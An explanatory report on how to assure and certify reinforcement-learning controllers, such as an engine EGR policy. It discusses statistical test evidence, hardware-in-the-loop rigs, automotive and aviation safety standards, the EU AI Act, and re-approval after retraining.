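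The model checker's 60.4 percent adds less than it seems to, because the group estimated the probability of moving from one state to another by counting moves in the 5,000 missions. Suppose that in 100 missions, 50 go straight to the destination and 50 pass close to the obstacle, and that 10 of the second group then arrive. The model calculates 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is the share of missions that arrived. The same holds for larger models if their starting states also come from the recorded missions. The calculation is exact, but its input rates are estimates, and with 5,000 missions the result has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

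The requirement on unsafe zones allows each mission at most 20 steps in them, but the tests report only averages, which can be below 20 even when some missions break the limit. For example, if three-quarters of missions spent 5 steps in unsafe zones and the rest spent 47, the average would be 15.5, even though a quarter of the missions broke the limit. Near the obstacle, the average was 23.48, so some missions must have exceeded 20.

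From random starts, the vehicle neither arrived nor collided in about a third of missions, so it must have run out of energy. Successful missions in the developers' tests used only 89 of the 250 units of energy on average, so in the failed missions the vehicle was probably getting stuck or driving in circles, in which case a larger battery would help little.

The wording of the 60 percent requirement, which the team should have settled in the first stage, determines whether the near-obstacle result violates it. If the rate applies to all missions together, random starts include some near the obstacle, and poor results there are acceptable as long as they are rare. If it applies to every starting position, the policy must reach at least 60 percent from the worst one. An engine developer must likewise decide whether a requirement applies to all starts together or also to cold starts alone.

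### HIL results in a case for the EGR controller

Suppose a developer wants to argue that the EGR policy is acceptably safe in one car model. The developer could use results from a rig like the one in Aachen in several parts of the assurance case, but they would be much stronger evidence in some parts than in others.

| Claim | What the rig contributes | What the argument still needs |
|---|---|---|
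| The control unit overrides excessive valve commands while the car pulls away | Direct evidence from the real control unit and valve | Proof that the tested software is the final version, and tests of all the conditions in which the limit applies |
| The engine does not stall while the car pulls away | Simulated launches without a stall | A plant model validated for launches, including cold engines and high altitude |
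| The controller remains safe as engines of this type age | Almost nothing | Bench tests with worn parts and data from cars in service |

To test the override claim, engineers can replace the policy's output with the worst possible command during a launch and measure how far the real valve opens. The engine model only has to produce signals realistic enough for the control unit to detect a launch, so an error in the model's soot equation would not affect the result.

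The stall claim depends on how much torque the simulated engine loses when exhaust gas replaces fresh air. Suppose the engine stalls below 500 rpm and the simulated speed was up to 60 rpm too high during launches in validation tests. The developer could then require every launch on the rig to stay above 560 rpm. With this margin, the argument accounts for the simulation error measured in validation, but only for launches similar to those tested.

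More rig time would not show how the policy performs on an ageing engine, because the Aachen engine model leaves out wear. Engineers could fit a worn valve to the rig to test the policy's response to slow or sticky movement, but they would still need a real worn engine to find out how wear affects combustion.

A sound assurance case also includes results that count against the controller. For the Aachen policy, the developer would have to explain why soot rose in the rig tests and show that the final version fixed the problem.

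### Standards for road vehicles

Car makers already follow standards for safety-related electronics, mainly ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018. It covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard for severity, exposure (how often the dangerous situation occurs) and controllability (whether the driver can prevent harm). These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding.

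Suppose engineers rate a stall in front of crossing traffic 3 out of 3 for severity, 2 out of 4 for exposure and 2 out of 3 for controllability, where a higher controllability rating means the situation is harder to control. The hazard is then ASIL A. If the situation arose often enough for an exposure rating of 4, the hazard would be ASIL C, and the standard would require more rigorous development and testing.

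ISO 26262 recommends hardware-in-the-loop rigs as one environment for testing embedded software. A team could follow this recommendation and still use a poor engine model, so the developer has to argue that the rig is realistic enough for each claim its tests are meant to support.

The standard also sets target rates for dangerous random hardware failures, such as a broken memory cell. The target is fewer than 10 per billion hours at ASIL D and fewer than 100 at ASIL B and C. There is no equivalent rate for software. A policy that opens the valve too far in a certain state will do so every time that state occurs. This is a systematic fault, which ISO 26262 addresses through requirements on development and testing. These requirements avoid the need to demonstrate extremely low failure rates by testing, which would take about 300 million failure-free hours for a rate of 10 per billion hours.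 But they rely on the development process to prevent faults, and they were designed with hand-written software in mind.

Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, point out that ISO 26262 does not account for the particular features of machine learning. They see a partial answer in ISO 21448, which covers hazards that occur without a malfunction. A learned controller can create such a hazard by behaving exactly as it was trained to. However, they criticise ISO 21448 for lacking strict criteria for typical machine-learning problems, such as inputs unlike the training data.

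ISO has published more specific guidance since that review. ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022, mainly covers driver assistance and automated driving, where safety depends on complex sensors. An EGR controller is outside that main scope, even if the standard's reasoning still applies. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which addresses the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles and links the two older standards. It covers random hardware faults, development errors and inadequate AI output, and it calls for an assurance argument. ISO issues a publicly available specification (PAS) faster and with less consensus than a full standard.

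ISO 26262 also lets engineers divide a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent parts, so that it does not rest entirely on the network. A conventional run-time monitor can meet the full ASIL, while the policy needs only ordinary quality management. Independence is difficult to show, and a shared sensor, such as the laser scanner on Nesti and colleagues' rover, would undermine it.

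### Standards for aircraft

DO-178C is the main software standard in aviation, and both the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept it. It assigns software to a level according to the worst effect a failure could have. For large aeroplanes, guidance on system safety sets a target rate for each class of effect.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target, per flight hour | Position of machine learning |
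|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | Outside EASA's initial limits |
| B | Serious injuries or a large loss of safety margin | 1 in 10 million | Outside EASA's initial limits |
| C | Much higher workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | Within the planned scope of ED-324 |
| D | Slight loss of safety margin | 1 in 1,000 | Within the planned scope of ED-324, and the FAA has agreed a method for one function |

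The rates apply to effects on the aircraft. As with cars, the software has no target failure rate of its own. DO-178C instead requires developers to meet up to 71 objectives, depending on the level. They must link each requirement to the code that implements it and, at the higher levels, show that their tests exercised the code thoroughly.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explains why requirements tracing and test coverage work badly for a neural network. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement, and test coverage loses its value. At Level A, testers of conventional code must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the code opens a valve when the engine is warm and the pedal is pressed, they have to vary the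 temperature and the pedal separately. A network performs all its multiplications and additions on every input, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage while showing almost nothing about the network's behaviour.

EASA has been working on guidance for learned systems since 2020, and its treatment of RL has changed in that time. Its concept paper of March 2024 covers systems that assist people or work with them. Companies can use the paper to prepare an application until formal rules exist, but EASA does not treat it as definitive. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency would initially accept only networks trained offline by supervised learning, and none at Levels A or B.

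EASA (2026) released a draft of the next version in June. It adds RL and what the agency calls advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. The consultation closed on 12 August.

EASA published its first proposal for binding rules in November 2025. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with RL to follow, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by September, as Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. As of December 2026, a company with an RL flight controller therefore has draft guidance to work from but no European rule written for such a controller.

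The industry standard is also unfinished. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International is writing ED-324, which SAE calls ARP6983, to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for conventional software. The draft went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, the committee still expected to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed it as a draft due on 31 December. The first release will cover only Levels C and D, and the committee plans a separate analysis of what the standard lacks for RL by the end of June 2027.

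The FAA has started with individual applications instead of a general standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the FAA's agreement with Collins Aerospace on a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is only Level D. Collins described the network, its training data and its operating domain, and supplied test results. They then agreed in writing which evidence would satisfy the existing rules. The network learned to reproduce an existing algorithm, so its developers had a reference for the correct output, which an engine or satellite policy trained by RL lacks.

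### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an independent conformity assessment. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. An RL controller that can stall a car in traffic could count as a safety component, even if its purpose is to reduce emissions.

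For cars and aircraft, however, most of the Act's duties do not apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under the existing vehicle and aviation laws. These requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. EASA presents its first proposal as a response to these requirements and links it to Article 108, which amends the aviation law. A lift with a learned safety controller would fall directly under the Act as adopted.

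An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has since postponed the EU's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For a car's engine controller, the later date matters less than when the Commission writes equivalent requirements into vehicle law.

### Adapting old standards or adding new evidence

Engineers and regulators disagree about how much of the existing framework they can keep. The FAA wants to keep it wherever possible and add new methods only where the old ones clearly fall short. This is reasonable because a trained policy that no longer changes runs as ordinary deterministic code, so hazard analysis, version control, timing analysis and HIL testing work much as they do for other software. Engineers and regulators also have decades of experience with existing standards, whereas a new process could produce a lot of paperwork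 before anyone knows whether it prevents accidents.

Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, follow the same approach. They keep DO-178C for the conventional parts of a Level D system and add checks on the data, the network and how people use it. This is easier at Level D because DO-178C does not require structural coverage of the code there, which avoids one of the worst mismatches that would apply in full at Level A.

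Their method combines the checks into a score out of 100, which is a poor basis for a safety decision. With equal weights, a system that scored 95 each for development, quality assurance and configuration management but 40 for verification would average 81, which their scale rates as "strong assurance". In an assurance case, the claims that depend on verification would instead lack support.

Those who want new kinds of evidence argue that the problem begins with the specification, before any code exists. In conventional software, engineers write down the intended behaviour as requirements and then implement it. Tambon and colleagues argue that for learned software the specification must also cover the data and the learning process. EASA has built its guidance around this idea, which it calls learning assurance. Under this guidance, developers must show that they found and corrected errors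 in the learning process and that the network works on inputs outside its training data.

Lee and colleagues go further, arguing that traditional safety cases assume stable systems with known failure modes, while developers often discover what an AI system can do only after training it. They write mainly about generative AI, and some of their reasons do not apply to a small engine controller. A policy with 800 fixed numbers does not gain new abilities when a user rephrases a request, and no outside supplier updates it without notice. Their point about missing specifications does apply, because nobody has written down the correct valve speed for every possible input to the EGR policy.

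The FAA also objects that ED-324 concentrates on how developers build a network and gives too little attention to how the finished network performs. It wants measurements of the deployed system, including its precision, expected error, sensitivity to small input changes and behaviour outside its operating domain. Evidence about the development process alone would be weak for RL, since the Aachen team could have documented every training run perfectly and still had a policy that produced too much soot on the rig.

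But the FAA's list does not fit RL neatly either. Precision and expected error require a known correct output, so RL developers would have to measure results over whole runs instead, such as how often the engine stalls. EASA asks for numerical limits on how well a network generalises, but these usually assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the test data. An RL policy influences its own future inputs, so changing the policy also changes the distribution.

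The case for some new evidence for RL controllers is therefore strong, although most of it can fit into existing processes. The reward, the plant model and the range of training conditions all shape the policy's behaviour, and a reviewer who examines only the final code would see none of them. Neither camp has an accepted answer to the hardest question, which is what evidence would be sufficient at the highest levels. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

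### Changing the policy after approval

Approval applies to a particular version of a controller in a particular system and does not automatically carry over when either changes. Under EASA's guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, a change to the processor or the development environment calls for an impact analysis to identify which earlier results no longer hold. Sridhar and colleagues propose version control, documentation and review for a retrained network, and a new certification if the change is significant. Their example, an aircraft system that identifies vehicles in images, had no structured procedure for updates, even though monitoring had shown that it was encountering vehicles missing from its training data.

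For road vehicles, UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to assess whether a software update affects an approved system before releasing it. If it does, they have to go back to the approval authority. The rule applies to a retrained network like any other software, but does not specify how much testing the new version needs.

An assurance case helps with that decision because it links each result to the claims that depend on it. For the EGR controller, an impact analysis might look like this:

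| Change | Results that could remain valid | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network of the same size | Execution-time bound, tests of the valve limit | Conversion checks, simulated and HIL drives, searches for failures, reliability tests |
| New processor or compiler | Simulation results for the trained network | Timing, conversion checks, fault injection and HIL tests |
| Same policy in a different engine | Timing and conversion checks, if the control unit is the same | Hazard analysis, plant-model validation, HIL and bench tests |
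| Use in colder weather | Timing and conversion checks | Hazard analysis, plant-model validation and tests at the new temperatures |

Retraining can also undermine evidence about parts that did not change. Engineers may have validated the engine model for the valve movements the old policy made. If the new policy opens the valve further at idle, as the Aachen policies did, they need the model to be accurate in conditions where nobody has compared it with a real engine. Before reusing the validation, engineers should check that the new policy stays within the validated range.

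A controller that keeps learning in service would change faster than anyone could repeat this work. The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, and will begin by approving only fixed ones. But where the AI Act applies directly, a system may continue to learn without a new assessment if its provider defined the changes in advance and the original assessment covered them. For an RL controller, this would mean setting limits that hold whatever the policy learns, such as a fixed bound on its correction, and showing that the machine stays safe anywhere within them.

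Engineers could concentrate their tests on the operating points that changed if they used Kampmeier and colleagues' lookup table instead of a network. They would still have to repeat complete drives, because changing the air target at one operating point also changes the pressures and temperatures with which the engine reaches the next.
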